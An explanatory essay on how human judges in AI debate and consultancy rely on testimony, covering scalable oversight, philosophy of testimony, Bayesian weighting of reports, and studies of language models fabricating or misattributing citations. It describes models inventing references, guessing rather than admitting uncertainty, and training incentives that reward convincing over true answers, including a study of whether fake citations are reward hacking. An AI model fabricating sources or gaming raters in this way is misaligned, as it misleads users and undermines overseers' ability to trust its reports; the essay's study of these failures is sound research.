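# How human judges of AI claims depend on testimony and unchecked sources

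## What a judge takes on trust when ruling on an AI's claim

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, or one attacks the other's answer, and a judge decides which answer to accept. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI system standing in for one. Researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Debate can work only as well as the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones. For most questions about the world, this depends on testimony, meaning any spoken or written statement that someone is expected to believe because a source says so. For example, a judge ruling on whether a drug lowers blood pressure relies on citations, reference works, expert opinion and things learned from other people years earlier, without having measured anyone's blood pressure.

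### Why bring in a second AI

Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. People rate a system's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more frequent. This method assumes that the raters can recognise a good answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how far that assumption holds. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a photograph. They cannot perform others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but they can recognise a good performance. For a third kind of task, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a human to detect, even after the system has explained its reasoning.

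The search for ways to supervise such answers is called scalable oversight. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, explains that people who do not understand the science in an AI-written report cannot give feedback that makes it more correct. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

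In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train both debaters, which may be two copies of one model, to win. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater that lies will tend to lose to an opponent that exposes the lie, and training will favour honest answers. Irving and colleagues based the idea on the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two champions play on from it and count the score at the end.

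Irving and colleagues meant the debates mainly for training, after which a system could give its answer without a debate. People can also hold a debate over a single answer that matters to them, and the human judge faces the same difficulty in both uses.

In consultancy, the comparison case, a single AI argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. In experiments, researchers usually assign the consultant its answer, which is wrong half the time, and no opponent argues against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) credits Michael and his co-workers with introducing the procedure in 2023. It also points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position, which makes consultancy a fair picture of ordinary chatbot use. If the chatbot cites a paper that doesn't exist, there is no opposing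 AI to point this out.

### Breaking an argument down to its leaves

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice cannot answer that, she concedes.

The two debaters could have argued about beaches or the weather in February instead. All the possible arguments and replies form a tree far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows a single path through it. Since each side picks the reply most likely to win, the outcome of a debate between strong debaters is evidence about the rest of the tree.

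A leaf claim is the statement at which a path stops, and the judge must accept or reject it without breaking it down further. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes an exhaustive version of the procedure that would split every claim into subclaims as far as possible and call on a human judge, or a simulation of one, at every leaf.

A judge can check some leaves, the claims where a debate ends, using only what is on the page and a little effort. Irving and colleagues give a method for settling how many primes there are in a range too large for anyone to search. A small range shows how it works. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must then say how many are below 50 and how many are from 50 up. These two figures must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half whose count is wrong,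 Alice splits that half in turn, and after a few rounds she has to make a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules for Bob without having to take either debater's word.

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar check on a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random, such as a speaker being free at a certain hour, and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule contains a conflict, this check finds one with probability at least 1/*J*, however cleverly the AI defends its work. Zhang and colleagues insist that each application must supply its own such guarantee, because a passed check is evidence only if it had a known chance of failing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate under similarly favourable conditions. Its judges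 see both the problem and the proposed answer, and they must verify or falsify what they see, with no hidden source material to recover.

Careful reading will show a judge whether a leaf claim about what a clinical trial found is clear and fits the rest of the argument, but not whether it is true. The judge can't examine the patients, and a false report of the trial can be as clear and coherent as a true one.

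The holiday debate ends on a claim of this sort. The judge has only Bob's word for how long a government office takes to expedite a passport. Irving and colleagues say that the human can judge the statement correctly in the sense that Alice does not expect to change the judge's mind with another reply. This tests whether the dispute is over. If Alice had answered that the service takes six weeks, the judge would have had one debater's word against the other's and would have needed to ask the passport office.

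The inventors of debate saw this limit from the start. Two AIs cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debaters were therefore allowed to show the judge small parts of a source too big to read whole, such as a passage from a web page, provided that the part shown cannot be a lie. In one game, the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They may say anything about it, and each may reveal one pixel, which the rules guarantee is genuine. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, made this a requirement for experiments, which must include some facts that the judge can either recognise as true when presented with them or look up. A judge who looks up a fact, however, is trusting a reference work instead of the debater.

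*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed it as an open question whether truth keeps its advantage in debate outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements". OpenAI conceded in *AI safety via debate* (2018), its announcement of the debate proposal, that humans might judge poorly even after the debaters had narrowed their dispute to the simplest facts.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets the judge put questions to a trusted oracle, which stands for human judgement and outside feedback such as search results or sensor readings. The paper's theorems about debate define a correct answer relative to the oracle's replies. If a search result is wrong, the error becomes part of what counts as correct, so no debater can win by pointing it out.

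### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an AI tells a judge that a food preservative is safe for adults at up to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. It cites a clinical trial in which 240 volunteers took that dose for twelve weeks without ill effects, and it gives the trial's authors, journal and year. A second AI replies that the trial does not exist.

The argument has narrowed from toxicology to a leaf claim that a particular trial exists. The judge cannot settle this seemingly easy question by reasoning, because the reference would have the right form whether or not the trial existed. The first AI could fabricate an abstract or a whole paper. The second AI cannot show the judge a missing paper, so it can only report that it searched and found nothing. Both are offering testimony, and each gains if the judge believes it.

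Suppose the judge searches for the trial in a database of medical journals. If nothing comes up, the judge trusts that the search software works, that the database covers this journal and year, and that the first AI didn't garble the title of a real paper. If the trial comes up, the judge trusts that the page really belongs to the journal it names and that nobody forged the record. Either way, the judge now relies on the people who compiled the database for this point, rather than on the two AIs.

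A ruling that the preservative is safe, on the strength of this trial, requires much more. The judge has to trust that:

- the authors are real people who ran the trial they describe;
- the volunteers took their capsules, and the capsules held this preservative at the stated dose;
- the staff asked about ill effects and wrote all of them down, including any that a sponsor would have liked to leave out;
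- whoever analysed the data did the statistics correctly, or the journal's referees would have noticed;
- nobody has since retracted the paper, or run a larger trial that came out differently;
- the two AIs are not both ignorant of a better study, or both keeping quiet about one.

These all depend on background beliefs that the judge held before the first AI opened the argument. The judge believes that comparing people who took a substance with people who did not is a good way to find out whether it does harm, that scientific journals reject some papers, and that a milligram is a thousandth of a gram. The judge learned nearly all of this from teachers and books. Without it, the citation would give the judge no reason to accept the claim, because the judge would not know what a trial was for.

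If the second AI is right that the trial is missing, the judge has learned something about the first AI but very little about the preservative. The judge has one less reason to think the preservative is safe, but no new reason to think it is dangerous.

### Four questions about a citation

The second AI challenged the citation on only one point. A judge has four questions to ask about any citation, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the later ones.

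1. Does the work exist? If there was no such trial, the AI has given a fabricated citation, a reference to a work that does not exist.
2. Does it say this? The trial may be real and may report that a third of the volunteers had headaches. The AI has then given a misattributed citation, a reference to a real work or person that did not say what the AI attributes to it.
3. Does what it says support the claim? Twelve weeks without ill effects in 240 healthy adults may be exactly what the paper reports, while the judge wants to know about people who will eat the preservative for forty years.
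4. Is the work itself reliable? A real paper, correctly quoted and to the point, can still rest on careless or invented data.

A catalogue or database can usually answer the first question, but the second needs the text of the paper. The third is closest to the prime numbers case, since the judge can compare the paper's finding with the AI's claim and see whether it supports the whole claim. An opposing debater can help by pointing out the gap, though the judge may still need some toxicology to know whether twelve weeks is long enough. The fourth question is about the capsules and the staff, which the judge can't observe directly, so the judge has to weigh one source's word against another's.

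### How much the judge is supposed to understand

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Sam Bowman set a demanding aim for this kind of supervision. Bowman, who worked on debate with collaborators at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, wants people to be able to use language models to answer factual questions that no human could otherwise answer, without deferring much to the model. Whenever people rely on an answer, he wants the process to end with "the human fully understood why that answer is correct".

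Bowman's version of debate follows from that aim. The judge reports a degree of confidence, which determines the debaters' rewards in training. If the judge is 75 per cent confident in one answer, its defender gets a small reward and the opponent a small penalty. A judge who thinks one side argued much better should still answer fifty-fifty if that side has not made a complete case. Bowman accepts that many debates will therefore end undecided, provided that the judge is right in the rest. Debaters must also back their factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or a piece of code that the judge can run.

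The judge can run the code to see what it does, but following the link only shows what somebody wrote. When an audience member asked what happens if both AIs are confidently wrong, Bowman answered that the human has to check everything, including that the evidence comes from its stated source and that the arguments are sound. He expected a successful case to be "pretty close to a proof", and expensive for that reason. In the preservative case, such a judge would find the paper, read it and test each inference, which would deal with the first three questions. The judge would then understand why, if the paper is right, the preservative is safe, but would still be relying on the paper's report that the volunteers came to no harm.

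How much this conflicts with Bowman's aim depends on what he means by understanding. His main concern is deference to the model, and a judge who relies on a journal has at least shifted trust to people who had no stake in this debate, although one of the AIs chose which of their papers to cite. On a stricter reading, the judge must understand the fact without taking anyone's word for any part of it. Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to believe what someone else says, but few would require that much, since a judge who did would have to answer fifty-fifty on the preservative question and on most medical questions.

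## When it is reasonable to believe what one is told

Nearly all philosophers who write about testimony agree that people learn from it. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought no kind of reasoning "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before believing a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the dispute with two cases. In one, a friend who is a reliable sports reporter tells a fan that her team won last night. In the other, the fan hears the same thing from a stranger she knows nothing about.

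Everyone accepts that the fan may believe her friend. Reductionists say that she needs some evidence of the stranger's reliability before she may believe him. Anti-reductionists say that she may believe him unless she has a defeater, which is a reason not to trust a source she would otherwise believe.

### Reductionism

Reductionists hold that trust in testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. The judge hears a statement, remembers how often similar statements have been right, and infers that this one probably is too. On this view, the judge's reasons for thinking the source reliable cannot ultimately rest on someone's word.

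The global version of this view requires the judge to have evidence that people in general mostly say true things. C. A. J. Coady, author of *Testimony* (1992), objected that nobody has such evidence. If the judge asks Bill whether Alice usually tells the truth, the judge then has to find out whether Bill does. Nobody has time to confirm in person even a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology.

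In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) agrees that the global project is hopeless, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. But she thinks nobody needs to complete it. In her local version, a hearer needs evidence only about this speaker on this occasion, which people can often get.

Fricker calls a speaker trustworthy about a statement if the speaker is sincere in making it and competent enough on the point that it would be true if the speaker sincerely said it. Fricker means this as a fact about the speaker. A judge who already knows that a preservative is safe also knows that an AI is right to call it safe, but learns nothing from this about whether to rely on the AI.

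According to Fricker, hearers get their evidence by monitoring the speaker. They stay alert, mostly without noticing it, to signs of dishonesty in the speaker's manner, and they draw on what they know about the speaker and the subject. An alert hearer who sees no bad signs may assume that the speaker is sincere. The hearer may also assume that the speaker is competent, but only on matters that people nearly always get right, such as their own names or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects, which clearly include the safe dose of a preservative, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

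Critics reply that a three-year-old learns from her parents without any such evidence about them, and that a traveller in a new country may reasonably believe a passer-by who points the way to the hotel. Fricker exempts children while they are still developing. In response to the traveller example, Tim Kenyon argues that a hearer can learn a good deal from the situation itself, even about a stranger.

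The most damaging objection comes from social psychology. Several philosophers cite evidence that people are poor at noticing when a statement is false. If so, a hearer who monitors a speaker and notices nothing wrong gains little reason to believe the speaker. Other researchers interpret the evidence differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open. Even if people read each other's faces and voices well, a judge reading an AI's text has no face or voice to assess.

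### Anti-reductionism

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume's, compared testimony to perception. People trust their eyes without first proving them reliable, and Reid thought they had a similar right to trust one another. In his view, God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and has given them some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Coady also defends a right to believe by default.

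Fricker rejects one of the main arguments for this right. The argument is that people plainly gain knowledge from testimony but generally cannot get independent evidence that a speaker is trustworthy, so they must be entitled to trust without it. She accepts that people gain knowledge this way, but thinks they can get the evidence. Coady's difficulty about Alice and Bill shows that nobody can check testimony as a whole, but a hearer may still be able to check Alice, because her past statements may have been easy to compare with the facts. Fricker's reply seems right, though it removes only one of the arguments for default trust, and she herself calls her paper half of a refutation.

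The usual objection to anti-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook containing a report, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder knows nothing about the aliens and so has no reason to distrust them, but it would still be irrational to believe the notebook. A judge reading an unfamiliar AI system's output for the first time is in a similar but less extreme position.

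Some anti-reductionists, including Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, reply that a hearer must also watch for defeaters. Fricker had already argued that someone who must constantly watch for signs of untrustworthiness is in effect assessing the speaker, which is what reductionists wanted. The two sides then give much the same practical advice, except when the claim is not about everyday matters and the hearer has looked for such signs and found no evidence either way. An anti-reductionist would let that hearer believe the claim, but Fricker would not.

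In a debate, default trust does very little to help the judge decide which AI to believe. In the preservative case, the judge has the same initial right to believe each AI about whether the trial exists, but because the AIs contradict each other, each gives the judge a reason to doubt the other. Default trust would matter more in consultancy, where nobody contradicts the AI.

### Lackey's two-sided account

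Lackey's own view, in *Learning from Words* (2008), sets one condition for the speaker and another for the hearer. The speaker must in fact be reliable. The hearer needs some reasons that do not come from testimony, but they only have to be strong enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational. The finder of the notebook does not meet the hearer's condition. Lackey hopes that a small child can meet it, because the standard is low. Critics of such mixed accounts suspect that they still face the old objections.

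Two cases from Goldberg show why the speaker should matter. Wilma has known for years that Fred is reliable, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he makes it up, which he has never done before, and it happens to be true. Wilma has the same evidence and is equally alert in both versions, yet she seems to know where Barney was only in the one where Fred knew.

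David Barnett has raised a difficulty for theories that make a hearer's justification depend on the speaker's reliability, and it seems to apply to Lackey's too. Suppose Rebecca tells a driver that traffic on one motorway is bad, and Umar tells the same driver that another is clear. Only Rebecca is reliable, but the driver has no way to tell, so it would be odd to say that the driver is justified in believing her but not Umar.

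A defender of Lackey could answer that the driver behaved equally well in both cases and was unlucky with Umar. That is a fair answer if the question is whether the driver knows something, but it does not help a driver who is still deciding whom to believe. A judge of AI claims is in the same position. The judge can meet the hearer's part of Lackey's account but can do nothing about the speaker's part. The people who train the AI have far more influence over whether it is reliable.

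### Hardwig on relying on experts

The speakers so far have mostly reported things that the hearer could in principle have seen. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) considers the harder case of expert opinion. He begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

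Suppose an expert has good evidence for a claim and a layperson has none. The layperson may still have good reasons to believe that the expert has such evidence, for instance because they know the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that the layperson's belief in the claim is then rational, even if they could never have carried out the inquiry, cannot assess its merits, and would not understand the expert's explanation of it. Otherwise, he says, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be.

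Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself, because someone who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient who doubts a doctor can ask other doctors, but is then just relying on more experts. Hardwig adds that the patient should not read up on the illness and then make a diagnosis alone. This view is hard to reconcile with Sam Bowman's aim that people who rely on an AI's answer should fully understand why it is correct. If Hardwig is right, most judges could not reach that understanding on most technical questions, however much the AI explained.

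Experts are in the same position toward one another. Hardwig argues that the relation between expert and layperson is essential to science and scholarship themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example, though philosophers usually discuss it as a case of group testimony. The United Nations Population Commission, which has 47 members, published a report in 2002. Suppose the report includes the statement that population has risen in North America, stayed level in Central America and fallen in South America. Different members worked on different regions, so before the report came out no single member had evidence for the whole statement.

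The preservative trial from the invented example would work the same way. The toxicologist who designed it would take the statistician's word for the analysis, and the statistician would take the nurses' word for who had a headache. If the judge asked another toxicologist for advice, that toxicologist would be relying on all of them.

Hardwig insists that a chain of testimony must end with someone who has the evidence. When an AI makes up a trial, there is no such person. Hardwig also acknowledges that laypeople face a choice when experts disagree, but mostly leaves that problem aside.

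One part of Hardwig's argument is doubtful. He says that B's reasons are evidence only that A knows what A is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself, because the case for the claim gets no stronger when B learns of A's evidence. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts Hardwig's picture of mutual reliance but rejects the idea that the layperson has no evidence. Almassi seems to be right, at least about judges. If A would have been less likely to say the same thing were it false, hearing it from A gives the judge more evidence than before, even though the total evidence that exists is unchanged.

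### Whether an AI's output is testimony

An AI's output is testimony in the broad sense, but many philosophers use the word more narrowly. In Coady's definition, a speaker testifies when they offer a claim as evidence, have the competence or credentials to state it truly, and direct it to people who need evidence on an unresolved question. Defenders of the assurance view go further and hold that a speaker who tells someone something invites that person's trust and vouches for the claim, and that this vouching helps justify the hearer's belief.

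A language model does not seem to vouch for anything it produces. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits the products of people's testimony but not the standing of someone who testifies, because it takes no responsibility for its output. The paper also predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves who said what, where a statement came from, or the exact words, which are the details a citation depends on.

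Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. They still accept that people can use the outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge.

One way to explain this is to treat the output as an instrument reading. Someone who has compared a barometer with the weather often enough can use it to forecast rain without treating its reading as testimony. Fricker describes a "barometer" approach to a group of creatures, in which an observer looks for correlations between their noises and the state of the world without regarding them as speakers. She doesn't count this as testimony because the observer learns from the correlations rather than by taking a speaker's word.

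*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers an airport loudspeaker announcement that might come from an employee or a computer. If assertion requires intention, the computer's announcement is only a "quasi-assertion". Passengers may still learn their gate from it, perhaps because all that matters is whether the information behind the sentence reliably causes it. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) applies a similar test to models' statements about their own minds. Such a statement is evidence only if it refers to the thing it reports and that thing causes it. She finds that models' answers change with the question's wording and show no dependence on the model's internal state.

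The same test makes sense for the preservative. If researchers ran the trial and published it, and the AI found their paper and reported it, the trial helped cause the AI's statement. If the AI produced a plausible reference from the general pattern of such references, no trial helped cause the statement. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which a model with no access to tracking data tells a customer that a package will arrive on Tuesday. The message is unjustified even if the package arrives that day.

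The comparison with instruments is limited because a barometer measures one thing, which a user can check, whereas an AI answers questions about almost anything. Its record on capital cities is weak evidence of its record on toxicology. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which is mainly about models' reports of their inner states, points out that people already adjust their trust in AI outputs by subject, difficulty and track record. It argues that people treat informants the same way, and that anyone who relies on AI testimony on some subjects needs a principled reason to dismiss it on others.

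Other philosophers propose a new category for AI output. Ori Freiman, for example, calls it "quasi-testimony". *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the notion of AI testimony and argues that the extra term is unnecessary. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, suggests treating AIs as if they were human testifiers, but only as a model, as scientists use analogies.

Lackey's work offers some support for a broad view of testimony. She distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires an intention to convey information, from hearer testimony, which requires only an act of communication that the hearer reasonably takes to convey information. She describes a teacher, Stella, who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately from the textbooks. Stella's pupils can come to know something that she does not believe. So a source need not believe what it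 passes on, though this doesn't settle whether an AI performs an act of communication.

Whether AI output is testimony or an instrument reading matters to a judge mainly because it affects default trust. A judge has no reason to trust a reading until someone has checked the instrument, while anti-reductionists extend initial trust to every speaker. Yet Reid based that trust on dispositions he thought God or nature had given to human beings. An AI gets its dispositions from training, and different training would give it different ones. An anti-reductionist could therefore agree that AI output is testimony and still think a judge should know something about the training before relying on the output.

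### How much one report should change a belief

A judge also needs to know how far to move. Hume gives a rule for this in his discussion of miracles. Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, weighs the event that a witness reports against the possibility that the report is false, and rejects whichever would be the greater miracle. Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact. In its odds form, the rule is:

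odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. It measures how strong the report is as evidence.

Suppose a judge starts with odds of 1 to 1, or 50 per cent, that the preservative is safe at the stated dose, and a source then says that it is safe. If this source asserts such claims 90 per cent of the time when they are true and 10 per cent when they are false, the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9. The odds become 9 to 1, and the judge should be 90 per cent confident.

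For example, there might be 1,000 claims of this kind, half of them true. The source asserts 450 of the 500 true ones and 50 of the 500 false ones, so 450 of the 500 claims it asserts are true.

Now suppose the source asserts such claims 95 per cent of the time whether they are true or false. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 95, or 1, so the judge should stay at 50 per cent. This source asserts 475 true claims and 475 false ones. It asserts true claims more often than the other source does, but its assertions provide no evidence because it asserts false claims just as often.

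The starting odds matter too. If the judge had given the claim one chance in a thousand of being true, a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise this to slightly under 1 per cent. The source would need a ratio of 999 to bring the judge to even odds, which is why Hume demanded so much of witnesses to miracles.

The rule also shows that a good track record can mislead. An AI that asserts every claim put to it, in a field where 95 out of 100 such claims are true, will be right 95 per cent of the time. Its likelihood ratio is still 1, because it asserts the false claims as well. Its record therefore doesn't help a judge with a question where the claim is less likely to be true. The judge needs to know how often the source asserts a claim when the claim is false.

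Reductionists and anti-reductionists can both use this arithmetic. A reductionist wants independent evidence that the likelihood ratio is above 1, while an anti-reductionist starts by assuming that it is. Some philosophers have used Bayesian analysis to explain how a hearer could acquire the reasons that reductionists ask for.

That assumption is hard to defend for an AI that developers have trained to convince. A judge who does not check whether a cited trial exists will reward a real citation and a well-made false one equally. Nothing in the training then discourages the AI from making the claim when it is false, so the likelihood ratio of its word tends towards 1. The AI needn't intend to deceive anyone. *The Polite Liar* argues that, in language models generally, training incentives can produce patterns that look like deception even though the system has no intentions.

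When researchers assign an AI consultant its answer, it argues for that answer whether the answer is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The same is true of two debaters with assigned sides, so the judge learns nothing from one saying yes and the other saying no. The judge can get evidence only from the support they offer, and only if that support would have been harder to produce for the wrong answer.

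Knowing how the AI was rewarded is therefore a limited defeater. Fricker distinguishes a condition that shows a speaker to be untrustworthy from one that only removes the right to assume the speaker is trustworthy. A reward for convincing does at least the second, so a judge who began at 50 per cent should stay there. A judge who mistakenly treated the AI as a source with a likelihood ratio of 9 would be 90 per cent confident in claims that are false half the time.

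Checking can restore some of the evidential value of the AI's assertions. Suppose judges look up enough citations, and penalise false ones heavily enough, that the AI comes to assert false claims only 19 per cent of the time while still asserting true ones 95 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of its assertions rises to 5, so an unchecked assertion should move a judge's confidence in a claim from 50 per cent to about 83 per cent. The judge would still need some way to learn that the rate had fallen to 19 per cent, since a single answer looks the same at either rate.

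## Fabricated and misattributed citations by language models

A judge who relies on an AI's citations needs to know how often they are fabricated or misattributed. Fabrication is the more obvious danger when a model works from memory. A model that can search the web has real pages to cite, but it can still cite one for a claim the page does not support.

### How a model writes a reference without a source

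A language model first learns to imitate a very large collection of text, in a stage called pretraining. It then writes one short piece of text at a time, choosing each piece according to how likely it is to follow everything before it.

Suppose someone asks a model without web access to cite a trial of the preservative from the earlier example. The model was trained on many references, so it can reproduce their form very well. It may begin with a surname common in toxicology, then add a title that names the preservative and a dose, a journal that publishes such trials, a recent year, and page numbers in the usual range. If the training text cited a real trial on the subject many times, the most likely words and numbers will form that trial's reference. If the text cited the trial once or never, they will form a typical reference instead. The model generates the reference the same way in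 both cases and never checks it against a catalogue.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title. All three titles were plausible for a computer scientist, but every title and year was wrong. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005.

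Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would cause such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. They compare writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. A model can take this test if the examiner counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must also write errors, and they prove a lower limit on how many:

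error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements the model could plausibly write, and E is the number of plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining.

Birthdays illustrate the limit. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is close to zero. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, a sorter can only guess and will be wrong about half the time. The limit is then close to 2 × ½, or 1, so nearly every such birthday the model writes will be wrong. For facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern, the error rate after pretraining should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays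 wrong.

Many details in a reference are arbitrary, since nobody can work out from a trial's subject that the report starts on page 412. Thousands of reference lists repeat the details of a famous paper, but an obscure one may appear in only a few. One would therefore expect models to invent more references on less studied subjects.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. The model fabricated 35 of its 176 citations, or 20 per cent. The rate was 6 per cent for major depression, 28 per cent for binge eating disorder and 29 per cent for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles, for 33 of the fabricated citations. Of these DOIs, 21 were real but led to unrelated articles, so a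 judge who clicked on one and saw a journal page might have taken the citation as confirmed.

Fabrication rates also differ considerably between models. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* covers only one childhood condition and a small number of citations. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 references, Zhipu Qingyan 4 of 17 and ChatGPT-4o 5 of 33. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenEvidence, a medical AI tool, fabricated none. However, reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references but only 3 of Gemini's 40. Another 34 of Gemini's were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up, which is the main reason it had no fabricated references.

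These rates come from older systems and do not carry over to the leading systems of late 2026. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported that GPT-5 produced significantly fewer hallucinations, or confident false answers, but that the problem remained stubbornly hard to solve fully.

### The incentive to guess

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Developers train models further after pretraining, often partly to make them hallucinate less, but the models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise similar model that answers "I don't know".

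If a wrong answer lost the model a point, the same guess would be worth 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8 points, and the model would score higher by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main tests. They think adding a few hallucination tests would make little difference while all the others still reward guessing.

This explains well why guessing persists, but it does not separate two possible causes of a fabricated citation. The model may lack the reference. Training may also have taught it that answers with references score well, whether or not the references are real.

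### Whether fake citations are a form of reward hacking

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate these causes. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to stand for. Here the measure would be whether an answer looks well sourced to raters who never look up the references. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before querying any model.

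The study used 900 questions, divided equally between US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third had well-known sources, a third had real sources that few people cite, and a third had no real source. Naboulsi put them to twelve models whose weights anyone can download. The models formed three families, two built on Llama 3.1 (with 8 and 70 billion parameters) and one on OLMo 2 (with 13 billion). Each family had one version from the end of pretraining and one from the end of each of three later training stages. The first of these stages trains the model on example answers, and the second on answers ranked by people or programs.

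Every model answered every question under four instructions:

- the question alone;
- a request for at least two academic citations;
- a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation;
- a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources.

Naboulsi's study produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Naboulsi looked up the citations in databases of papers and court cases, then used a language model with web search to examine those that the databases did not confirm.

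If training had taught the models to fabricate references when the incentive was strongest, fabrication should have risen fastest on questions with rarely cited sources. The estimated share of answers to those questions with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8 per cent in the pretrained versions to 56.7 per cent in the final ones. But it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources, so the prediction failed. With twelve models, the study had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Adding three models raised this to 83 per cent, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction.

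The instructions had a much clearer effect. Across all the questions, asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34 to 74 per cent in models trained further after pretraining. Asking for a long answer raised it to only 45 per cent, so length does not explain the rise. In the pretrained versions, asking for citations lowered the share from 9 per cent to under 1 per cent, mainly because they mostly stopped citing anything. One of the three models added later, the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like the further-trained models, and Naboulsi does not know why.

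Asking these models for sources, as a cautious judge might, made invented sources far more common. Telling the models that they could admit uncertainty reduced the share of answers containing any citation to 32 per cent, from 68 per cent for the question alone.

Naboulsi also built a simple program that scored answers only on surface features of their citations, such as number and format, without checking whether the citations were real. It scored OLMo 2's final version above the pretrained version in 86 per cent of pairs, but the figure fell to 52 per cent when both answers had the same number of citations. A careless rater who judged citations this way would reward a model for citing more, but hardly at all for making its references look more scholarly.

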